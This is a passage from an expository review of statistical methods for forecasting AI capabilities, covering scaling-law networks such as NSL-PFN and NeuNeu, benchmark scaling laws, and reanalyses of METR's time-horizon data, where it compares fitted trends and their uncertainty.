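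Sampling is slow and needs a prior that can be written as a formula. A *prior-data fitted network* avoids both problems. Researchers write a program that generates synthetic curves, hide the later part of each curve and train a neural network to assign high probability to the hidden part. With enough examples, the network's output approximates the predictive distribution that Bayes' rule would give with the program as the prior. In 2023, Adriaensen and colleagues released LC-PFN, a network of this kind for learning curves in general. Lee and colleagues trained another, NSL-PFN, on 1.6 million synthetic scaling curves.

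Some of these synthetic curves fall smoothly. Others fall with one to three breaks, where the slope changes. The rest fall, rise and fall again to imitate *double descent*, in which a model's error rises temporarily as the model or its training data grows. For every falling stretch, the program picks one of two variants of the power law, one that levels off and one that starts flat. It then draws the constants at random and adds noise.

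The program also decides where the visible part of each synthetic curve ends. If a curve only falls, the visible part includes every break. If it falls, rises and falls again, the visible part reaches at least into the rise. Lee and colleagues used these rules to ensure that the network never trains on a curve that breaks after a visible fall. The network does train on many rises that end, which helps it where a fitted chain of power laws fails by extending the last rise forever.

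Lee and colleagues tested the network on real curves, including 72 from image classifiers and 192 from language models. The table gives typical percentage errors. For three curve families, it compares a forecast from the best-fitting parameters with one averaged over sampled parameters.

| Curve | Image, best fit | Image, averaged | Language, best fit | Language, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law that levels off | 6.2% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
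| Power law that starts flat | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Chain of power laws | 4.1% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| NSL-PFN (many shapes) | – | 2.8% | – | 2.7% |

Averaging over curve shapes improved accuracy much more than averaging over parameters within one family, which had no consistent effect. When Lee and colleagues trained versions of NSL-PFN on only one of the two power-law relatives, the image errors were 5.0% and 6.4%. Using both reduced the error to 3.8%, adding breaks reduced it to 3.2%, and then adding rises reduced it to 2.8%. On these curves, at least, the choice of family caused more error than the parameters did. The extra shapes can increase error where the real curves are simple, as on a smaller set of language curves, where adding rises raised it from 1.5% to 1.9%.

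The main reason to average is to get the uncertainty right, and the choice of family mattered even more for that. On sixteen double-descent curves, the ordinary power law with a floor, averaged over sampled parameters, gave the hidden results a mean log density of −10.8, compared with 2.6 for NSL-PFN. On a typical hidden point, the power law's density was over 600,000 times lower. The power law's forecast was fully Bayesian, but a power law can't rise, so sampling its parameters couldn't put much probability where the results were.

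LC-PFN had a very slightly better log score than NSL-PFN on the 192 language-model curves, and one of the sampled power-law families was better calibrated than NSL-PFN on images. When the visible part of a double-descent curve stopped before the rise, NSL-PFN predicted that the fall would continue, as it was trained to do.

### Learning from real runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network called NeuNeu to predict a model's later accuracy on a task. The network learned from 144 real training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 data sets. It takes the model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 words of test text, and predicts five percentiles of the later accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th. Its training penalizes predictions that are too low and too high unequally, in a ratio set by the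 percentile. For the 90th, each point by which the result exceeds the prediction is penalized nine times as heavily as each point by which it falls short.

In the tests, NeuNeu used the accuracies from the first 20% of a run to predict those in the other 80%. Its mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws, which map average loss to accuracy through an S-curve fitted separately for each task, had an error of 3.56 points.

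NeuNeu and the logistic laws each had information that the other lacked. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true average loss at every future checkpoint, which no real forecaster would have. But they fitted those laws to other runs beforehand and didn't adjust them to the early accuracies of the run being forecast. NeuNeu had those accuracies, and they seem to matter a great deal, since a version of NeuNeu that used nothing else achieved about 90% of the full model's improvement over the logistic laws.

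LC-PFN was also given the early accuracies, but on average it only roughly matched the logistic laws. The published averages mostly reflect results on a single exam, MMLU, whose subjects make up 57 of the 66 tasks. On MMLU, LC-PFN's error was 3.8 points and the logistic laws' was 3.6, neither much better than the 3.9 from predicting the average accuracy of the training runs. On the other nine tasks, LC-PFN's error averaged 3.0 points, against 3.6 for the logistic laws.

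Comparing LC-PFN with the reduced version of NeuNeu is more informative because both forecast from early accuracies alone. Over all 66 tasks, LC-PFN's error works out to about 3.7 points and the reduced version's to about 2.1. LC-PFN was trained on synthetic curves meant to cover machine learning in general, while NeuNeu was trained on results from real language models on mostly the same tasks. Most of the gain probably came from that training data rather than from dropping the logistic formula. A forecaster of frontier models has far fewer comparable runs to learn from.

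NeuNeu predicted well in some unfamiliar cases. Hu and colleagues tested it on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The logistic laws' errors were about four times as large on these models as on repeats of familiar runs, and NeuNeu's errors were lower than the laws' throughout. NeuNeu also did no worse on thirteen tasks that the researchers had left out of its training.

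The interval between NeuNeu's 10th and 90th percentiles contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended 80%. That is good coverage of the middle of the distribution, but a developer may care about a 5% chance that the next model is dangerous. NeuNeu's highest percentile is the 90th, so it can only indicate whether the chance of crossing a threshold is above or below 10%. To estimate smaller probabilities, it would have to be trained to predict higher percentiles and checked against many more results.

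### Adding early results from the target run

A developer could wait for some of a run's early results before forecasting the rest. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) measured how much this helps. They gave records of past training runs, as rows of a table, to TabPFN, a network that had learned general-purpose prediction from synthetic tables, and did not retrain it. They tested this on Delphi, a public *ladder* of language models, meaning a series trained by one recipe with increasing amounts of compute. The 81 smaller Delphi runs served as history for predicting the loss curves of seven larger ones.

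Forecasts from history alone had a mean error of 0.058 in loss. Adding the first 20% of the target run cut the mean error by 56%, to 0.025, but improved the forecast for only four of the seven runs. With half of the target run visible, the mean error fell by 43% and only three runs improved. The lower mean evidently comes from a few large corrections, and the extra data was about as likely to worsen the forecast for an individual run as to improve it.

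The benefit also appeared with XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees rather than a network trained for Bayesian prediction. Its error was 0.024 with the same history and the same 20% of the run visible. With 80% visible, its error was 0.018, less than half of TabPFN's. A power law fitted to the visible part of each run did much worse than both.

On 25 August 2026, before the results existed, Li and Liu also froze a forecast for the Marin Hero Run, a public training run of a model with about 535 billion parameters. They used data from four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Over the next fourteen checkpoints, the forecast's mean error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the scaling law that the Marin project had published. However, the project had fitted its law to only the four smaller runs. Given only those runs, TabPFN did worse than the law, with an error of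 0.079, so its advantage came from the early results of the large run.

All fourteen checkpoints fell inside the forecast's 90% intervals. They came from a single run, so they are much weaker evidence than successes on fourteen separate runs, and the intervals may have been too wide. For the end of training, the 90% interval ran from a loss of 1.85 to 2.46. The run had already reached 2.25 with less than 15% of its training done, so about a third of that interval was above a loss the model had already reached. By 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed, so the forecast for the end of training remained untested.

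Li and Liu forecast final loss most accurately by combining a fitted law with a neural network, TabPFN. The law, of the kind that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data, and can extrapolate beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. TabPFN then used the results of similar runs to predict how far each run would depart from the law. On the seven large Delphi runs, the mean error was 0.149 for the law alone, 0.053 for the network alone, and 0.009 for the two combined, which was about half the error of the Delphi team's own earlier forecast. The combined error was 0.032 for the largest model, which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the data used for the forecasts.

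Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, combined the two in the opposite order. They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that makes similar settings produce similar curves, to predict loss curves for model sizes they had not trained from the curves of models they had. They then fitted a power law to the real and predicted curves together, and repeated the process to see how much the law varied. This resembles predictive resampling, since the law's parameters come from simulated results. Their collections held at most thirty curves, and the uncertainty shrank when they chose the next model to train by finding the least certain predictions. A developer could use the same idea to choose the small experiments from which it would learn most about a large run.

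### When fitted laws work for benchmark scores

Loss is easier to extrapolate than the test scores that define thresholds. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Accuracy followed a simple law in loss on only 18 of them (39%). On others, accuracy fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend.

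The pattern also depended on seemingly minor choices. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages, the ranking of two training sets for a conversational question-answering task reversed. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose and fell with scale in one research group's models but followed a clean scaling law in another's. The groups had trained on some of the same data, but their setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

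Lourie and colleagues sorted known results by shape without holding any out, so the 39% isn't a success rate for forecasts. They also counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular because they considered it hard to extrapolate, although many forecasters fit S-curves. Still, their examples are a good reason to distrust a scaling law checked only on a different set of models.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

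−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The formula produces an S-shape. If α is 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, so an accuracy of 5% becomes 15%, then 30%, then 47%. From 76%, the next tenfold increase adds only about 8 points.

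They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to the smaller ones and predicted the larger ones, which used up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. In a separate comparison, forecasts that first predicted loss and then used it to predict benchmark scores missed by about 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law, perhaps because errors in the first stage carry over into the second.

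A more flexible curve with one break had a mean error of 2.5 points on the same twelve benchmarks, so the simple law was slightly more accurate on average. But the flexible curve was more accurate on six of the twelve, and the differences were large in both directions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the simple law was off by 2.6 points and the flexible curve by 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they were off by 5.6 and 8.1. The flexible curve also fitted the smaller models more closely on average, so how well a curve fitted did not indicate how well it would forecast. Using either curve for every benchmark would have meant using the less accurate one half the time, which is a practical argument for averaging the two.

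Different test conditions explain part of the disagreement between Krajewski and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and fitted each law to models that were trained on the same data mixture and scored at least 5 points above chance. When they trained a second set of models on web text alone, the law still fitted eight of the benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. They warn that fits are fragile below a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They don't provide calibrated intervals, so a developer would have to estimate the uncertainty itself.

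The requirement to score above chance is a problem for dangerous capabilities, because a developer wants a warning while every model still fails. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tries to get information from those failures by giving models help. One method shows a model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows it the whole solution with some words masked. A third lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each word of the answer. Small models that score zero unaided begin to succeed as the help increases, and more help has roughly the same effect as more compute. The researchers fit one S-curve to all the results and use it to calculate what a larger model would score with no help.

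In the Delphi ladder, a model trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The hinted law, fitted with the teacher method to models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute, predicted this score to within 3 points. A standard S-curve fitted to the same smaller models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The worst standard forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted almost 100% for a larger one that scored 12%.

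A predictive distribution would have better reflected the uncertainty in that last case. Two scores near zero barely constrain where an S-curve will rise, so an average over plausible curves would have been extremely wide and not much use. The hinted forecast missed by only 3 points because the experimenters had collected more information, which no method of averaging can replace.

The hint methods require a correct worked solution for every task, and the teacher method also requires a suitable teacher. The forecasts were poor when the researchers made a teacher by showing the solutions to another model in the same family. The Delphi results depended on repeated training runs with different random starting points. With a single run at each level of compute, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Averaging also helped on Delphi. One of the two methods that reveal part of the solution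 forecast too high and the other too low, so their equal-weight average was much better than either.

### Predicting the scores of released models

Developers rarely publish training curves for released frontier models, so forecasters have to work from a table of models and benchmark scores in which many scores are missing. The item response model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can predict those missing scores.

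Ho and colleagues tried a version of this with METR's time horizons. They took the models that had both an ability estimate and a horizon, fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and predicted the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 of 38 that had enough models in common with METR's data. Pooling many tests evidently helps to predict another test, at least for models of the same generation as those in the fit. This is easier than forecasting because the models being predicted already exist and have taken other tests.

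Their actual forecast extends the trend in ability three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028, and converts this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so modest uncertainty about ability becomes large uncertainty about horizons. The ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 11.5. The 95% range for the rate of progress, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, would produce almost exactly that factor by itself if the conversion had no error. The interval therefore seems to include uncertainty about the rate of progress but not about the line relating ability to horizon. It is probably too narrow, because that line left 15% of the variance unexplained and the forecast extends it far beyond any model in the data.

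Ho and colleagues also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve. Forecasts of when models will pass those benchmarks would then tend to be too late. They also point out that a single ability score hides specialization. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that uses images. A forecast of general ability could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at the particular skill a threshold concerns.

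The simple S-curve in *Prescriptive Scaling* did about as well as a more flexible one, so the shape of the curve may be a smaller problem within the observed range of scores than the tests on training runs suggest. Beyond that range, forecasters need tests that hold out the newest and strongest models, like the Apollo Research backtest discussed later with the published forecasts.

### The distance to the frontier

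A threshold that no model has reached is outside the data, and Li and Liu tested a similar case. They used records of smaller models to predict the benchmark accuracy of models with 750 million and 1 billion parameters. In their initial data, 84% of the 1-billion-parameter results were higher than any accuracy among the training examples. Adding results from earlier checkpoints reduced the errors, but the predictions for those models were still 2.4 points too low on average. XGBoost's error on them was more than twice as large as TabPFN's. Methods that predict by analogy with past cases tend to stay close to those cases, so near a new record they will often make the dangerous mistake of predicting too low. A fitted law is less tied to past cases, which may be why Li and Liu's combination worked so well for loss.

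There are also fewer independent tests than accuracy curves. NeuNeu's 144 training runs produced 9,504 curves, one for each of 66 tasks per run, but its tests used only eighteen runs. Most of these were the same six model sizes trained twice, once with a new random start and once on a new data set. Coverage of 77.6% over thousands of points from these runs is encouraging, but it can't show how often the intervals would fail when a developer changes its methods.

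The runs in a ladder usually share one recipe, but frontier developers change their methods between models. Much of a frontier model's ability also comes from training after the initial stage of learning from text. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their laws only to that initial stage and note that later training can change the scores. The reasoning models that sped up progress in 2024 came from this kind of change, which a ladder built with the old recipe would not have predicted.

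These methods are most useful to a developer that has already settled on a recipe. It can train a ladder of small models, forecast the large one and revise the forecast during the run, which outsiders who see only released models can't do. But if training takes four months, a forecast made a fifth of the way through arrives only about three months before the end. That is enough time to prepare extra tests, but not to do the eight months of security work in the example at the start. For that, the developer would have to forecast before the run began, when it had only the ladder and might not have a final recipe yet.

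## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

Forecasters outside the AI companies, who don't have series of small models of increasing size to extrapolate from, often use METR's public record of which AI models passed which tasks. Several analysts have fitted their own statistical models to versions of this record. Because they use nearly the same data, most of the disagreement between their forecasts must come from how they analyze it.

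### From passes and failures to a doubling time

METR's own analysis fits a logistic curve for each AI model, then a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that each AI model tried about eight times. Many tasks belong to families of closely related tasks, so they weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

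The slope of their line gave a doubling time of 207 days. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Every AI model is tested on the same tasks, so if the suite happens to include tasks that are easy for their length, every estimated horizon will be too long. This error raises the whole trend line but barely changes its slope, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Forecasting a threshold date requires both, however, and the random resampling doesn't account for uncertainty about whether to fit a logistic curve in the first step or a straight line in the second.

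### Four trends that fit about equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, combined the two steps of METR's analysis into one Bayesian item response model. Each AI model's ability varies around a trend in release date. Each task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random component. This component is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI model as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

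Moss tried four shapes for the trend: a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. On results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, all four had a Brier score of 0.067. Their leave-one-out log scores, totalled over all the results, differed by at most about 6 points. The forecasts differed far more. These are the mean dates, with 95% intervals, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years (the second figure comes from a forecast of when AI will automate programming):

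| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Moss's straight-line fit has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. Starting from the horizons of late-2025 AI models, that rate reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 only if a month means about 720 hours, the full length of a calendar month. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, and on that definition the straight line would reach the threshold about nine months sooner, around the end of 2027. The definition of a month therefore shifts the date almost as much as the choice between the straight line and the quadratic, which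 give dates ten months apart.

The leave-one-out scores could hardly have separated the trends anyway. Each score tests the prediction of one AI model's result on one task, and the model's results on the other 227 tasks already make its ability clear, so the trend barely affects the prediction. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior.

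Averaging over the curves helps here, up to a point. Suppose a developer gives Moss's four trends equal weight. Based on a rough reading of the intervals, the chance of a one-month horizon (in Moss's sense) by the end of 2027 is close to zero for the straight line and the S-curve, about a half for the power law and about two thirds for the quadratic. The average is a little under 30%. Without the S-curve, it is nearly 40%. For the end of 2028, leaving out the S-curve raises the average from about 70% to over 90%. The averaged forecast reflects the uncertainty about the trend better than any one row of the table, but it depends heavily on whether the S-curve is included, and the scores aren't enough to decide that.

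Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a power law close to it would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four trends to the longer record. The gap in scores shrank to about 3 points, so the extra years didn't help to choose between the trends. The longer record also has a kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

### A bend or a ceiling

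A data science student who replied to Moss fitted a line with one bend, in early 2024. The line was more than seven times as steep after the bend as before it. Stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight, more than it gave the straight line. The student said that the two fitted almost equally well and that the result only leaned toward the bent line. That caution seems right, since these scores have the same weakness as Moss's.

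The date of the break is more interesting than the weight, because Ho and colleagues also found a break, in April 2024, using a different set of benchmarks. Both estimates come before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, so either they are off by some months or something else had already sped up progress. The bent line allows only one change of pace, in the past, so anyone who extends it to make a forecast is assuming that the newest slope will last.

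Others expect growth to slow instead. Ge and two colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of fifteen frontier AI models, the latest from November 2025, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison unfairly favours the S-curve, as they acknowledge. They minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted the horizon's logarithm. When the error is measured in minutes, nearly all of it comes from the newest AI models. A 10% error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for GPT-4's 5 minutes adds less than 30. The S-curve also had more freedom to fit the data than METR's curve, and nobody tested either on held-out results.

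The S-curve's ceiling has since proved too low. An S-curve of this kind is steepest at half its ceiling, and this one is steepest in June 2025. METR's estimates for the models on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month the paper came out, and even the lower end of METR's interval for it, 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes), is well above that ceiling.

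Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which the horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base curve is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. However, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found fast progress in November 2026.

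The idea behind the second model is harder to dismiss than the dates it predicts. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, with their steepest points evenly spaced, grows rapidly until the last curve levels off, then stops growing. METR's exponential trend could therefore come from a series of breakthroughs, each sustaining growth as gains from the previous one ran out. If so, extending the trend assumes that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models will arrive on time.

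### What 80% success means

A 50% chance of success is an odd standard for many thresholds, and METR also publishes 80% horizons, which in the original data were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Moss noted that "80% success" could mean either an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length or an 80% pass rate on randomly chosen tasks of that length.

If tasks of a certain length are equally likely to be easy, typical or hard, and an AI model passes 98% of the easy ones, 80% of the typical ones and 21% of the hard ones, it passes a random task of that length only 66% of the time. It can reach 80% on random tasks only if they are shorter, so its 80% time horizon depends on whether the 80% refers to typical tasks or random ones. This ambiguity disappears at 50%, where the same spread of difficulty gives rates of 94%, 50% and 6%, which average 50%.

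Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks and are about ten times too long for random ones.

Kwa disagreed about what METR measures. METR fits its curve to all the tasks near a given length, easy and hard together, without calculating an average difficulty for that length, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical-task horizon, but doubted that it was the random-task horizon either, because nobody had explicitly averaged over the spread.

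Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had meanwhile built another Bayesian model, using the same random-task definition as Moss and nearly the same data. Barry's 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. Moss's were much shorter than METR's, at about 5 minutes against 42 for the newest AI model that Kwa compared. Barry's and Moss's estimates thus differed by more than a factor of ten.

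Barry's best guess at the reason was the tasks that METR never timed a person on, whose lengths experts had estimated. Moss used one figure for the spread in difficulty across all tasks, so when an expert misjudged a task's length, the task looked unusually hard or easy for AI models. Barry had handled these tasks separately. If Barry is right, much of Moss's gap comes from errors in the human times rather than from the AI models.

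The ambiguity affects dates less than levels, but it still matters. Under Moss's straight-line fit, models reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029 for a typical task and in October 2030 for a random one. Under the quadratic fit, the gap is eleven months. If a developer defined a threshold by an 80% horizon without specifying typical or random tasks, the forecast date for crossing it could differ by a year or more depending on the interpretation.

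A simpler problem with 80% horizons is that a logistic curve has only two parameters, so METR can't fit its upper part separately from its middle. As a result, an AI model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations.

### Getting better and scoring worse

In a March 2026 METR note, Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. This lowered the model's estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

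Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is shallower and stays higher at long task lengths. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so no failures there can lower the curve. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Among the AI models Barry tried this on, the horizon shrank much only for Opus 4.6, the newest and so the one forecasters care about most, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

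Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Barry then hid one task family at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by every AI model did best, so METR's separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

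The choice of tasks affected the estimates as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks where the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

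Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 accounts for this uncertainty, and estimates from the alternative curves generally fall within it. But most of these curves give a lower 50% horizon, so a forecaster who uses 12 hours as a central estimate is probably starting too high.

### How long a task takes a person

Errors in the human completion times also carry over into the horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks ranked as longest are probably ranked there partly because their lengths were overestimated, as happens with the largest values in any noisy list. This overestimation makes the horizons of the strongest AI models too long.

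To estimate how much noise in the task lengths inflates the horizons, Barry added extra noise, measured how the horizons responded, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks. If horizons double every 131 days, starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours would delay a one-month horizon by about five months. Barry warns against relying on these numbers. For frontier AI models, the right correction could be anything from zero to a 60% reduction.

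METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, so the average is too short if slow workers tend to give up. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

Such errors shift threshold dates but barely affect the doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) moves a threshold date by about five months in either direction. The slope could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent AI models would have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

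Changing the horizon's definition can alter the trend's slope far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that measure, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The new horizon is the task length at which the AI model's falling reliability curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small rise in one moves the crossing a long way. A human curve 72% as steep as the AI model's would be enough to explain the whole difference, so both doubling times could describe the same improvement.

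Analysts can settle some questions with METR's data. The student who fitted the bent line also compared three distributions for how people's times on the same task vary. A heavy-tailed Student t distribution beat the log-normal by 67 points of log score and the Weibull, which Moss had suggested trying, by 122. Moss had found a gap of only about 6 points when comparing shapes for the trend. METR has hundreds of timed human attempts but only about a dozen frontier AI models measured on the newer suite.

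### The flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow any smooth rising curve, the same one for all 26 AI models in their data. They found that difficulty in this task suite barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

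They tested this on held-out task families, using four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. Their curve did better than Barry's shared-slope version in all twelve combinations. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so using the new one hardly changes the starting point for a forecast made today.

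Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. The straight line on METR's chart therefore seems to show a steady trend in general ability on METR's tasks, rather than in hours. Converting ability into hours is a separate step, and the conversion isn't steady.

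For a one-month threshold (167 hours), the weak point is the conversion from human time to difficulty. The task suite ends at 30 hours, about two and a half doublings short of the threshold, or eleven months at the recent pace. AI models could cross that range in a single release if difficulty is flat over it, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, or take years if difficulty rises steeply. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to continue on longer tasks. All four of Moss's trends use the same straight-line conversion, so averaging over them leaves this uncertainty out.

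### New tasks, new history

METR replaced its original task suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured how long humans took for only five of them.

METR's time-horizon estimates changed when it revised its tasks and the software that runs the tests, even though the models had not been retrained. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, an increase of 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. With lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models, the fitted trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The software change had a smaller effect overall, although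 on the old tasks it alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes.

In a plug-in forecast that starts from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the horizon reaches 167 hours in May 2028 with the old figures (a 138-minute horizon and a 165-day doubling time). With the new figures, it gets there in August 2027, more than nine months earlier. A forecast made before the release that GPT-5's horizon would be between 100 and 200 minutes would have been right under the first suite and wrong under the second.

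Bayes' rule takes past observations as fixed, so it can't account for revisions to earlier time-horizon estimates. A forecaster who treats those estimates as observations has to redo the forecast from the start when they are revised.

The difficulty comes from treating a time horizon as an observation, when it is a fitted quantity that depends on the curve, the weights, the human times and the choice of tasks. METR observes whether an AI model passed or failed each attempt at a task. Those records stay the same when an analyst changes the curve, and they carry over to a new suite for every task that METR leaves unchanged. The item response models of Moss and of Nguyen and Fithian already give probabilities for passes and failures, so they can forecast these results directly.

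Forecasts of passes also look much less uncertain than forecasts of horizons. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon spans a factor of twelve, but the model's fitted curve is so shallow that, with the slope held fixed, the ends of the interval correspond to passing about 38% and 73% of 12-hour tasks. The same curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 17% chance of passing a month-long task, and the ends of the interval give 11% and 37%. METR has no month-long tasks, so these figures depend entirely on the curve continuing beyond 30 hours.

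## Published forecasts compared with later results

In nearly all the tests so far, analysts chose the forecasting method after the results existed, so they could have picked a method because it fit those results. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. Few specify a quantity and a date precisely enough to score, but several from 2025 and 2026 do.

### From release date to benchmark score

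*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), written partly by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted how well AI agents would perform at the start of 2026. An agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it run commands and read the results until it finishes a task. The paper used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in open-source software), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, on which human experts score 1).

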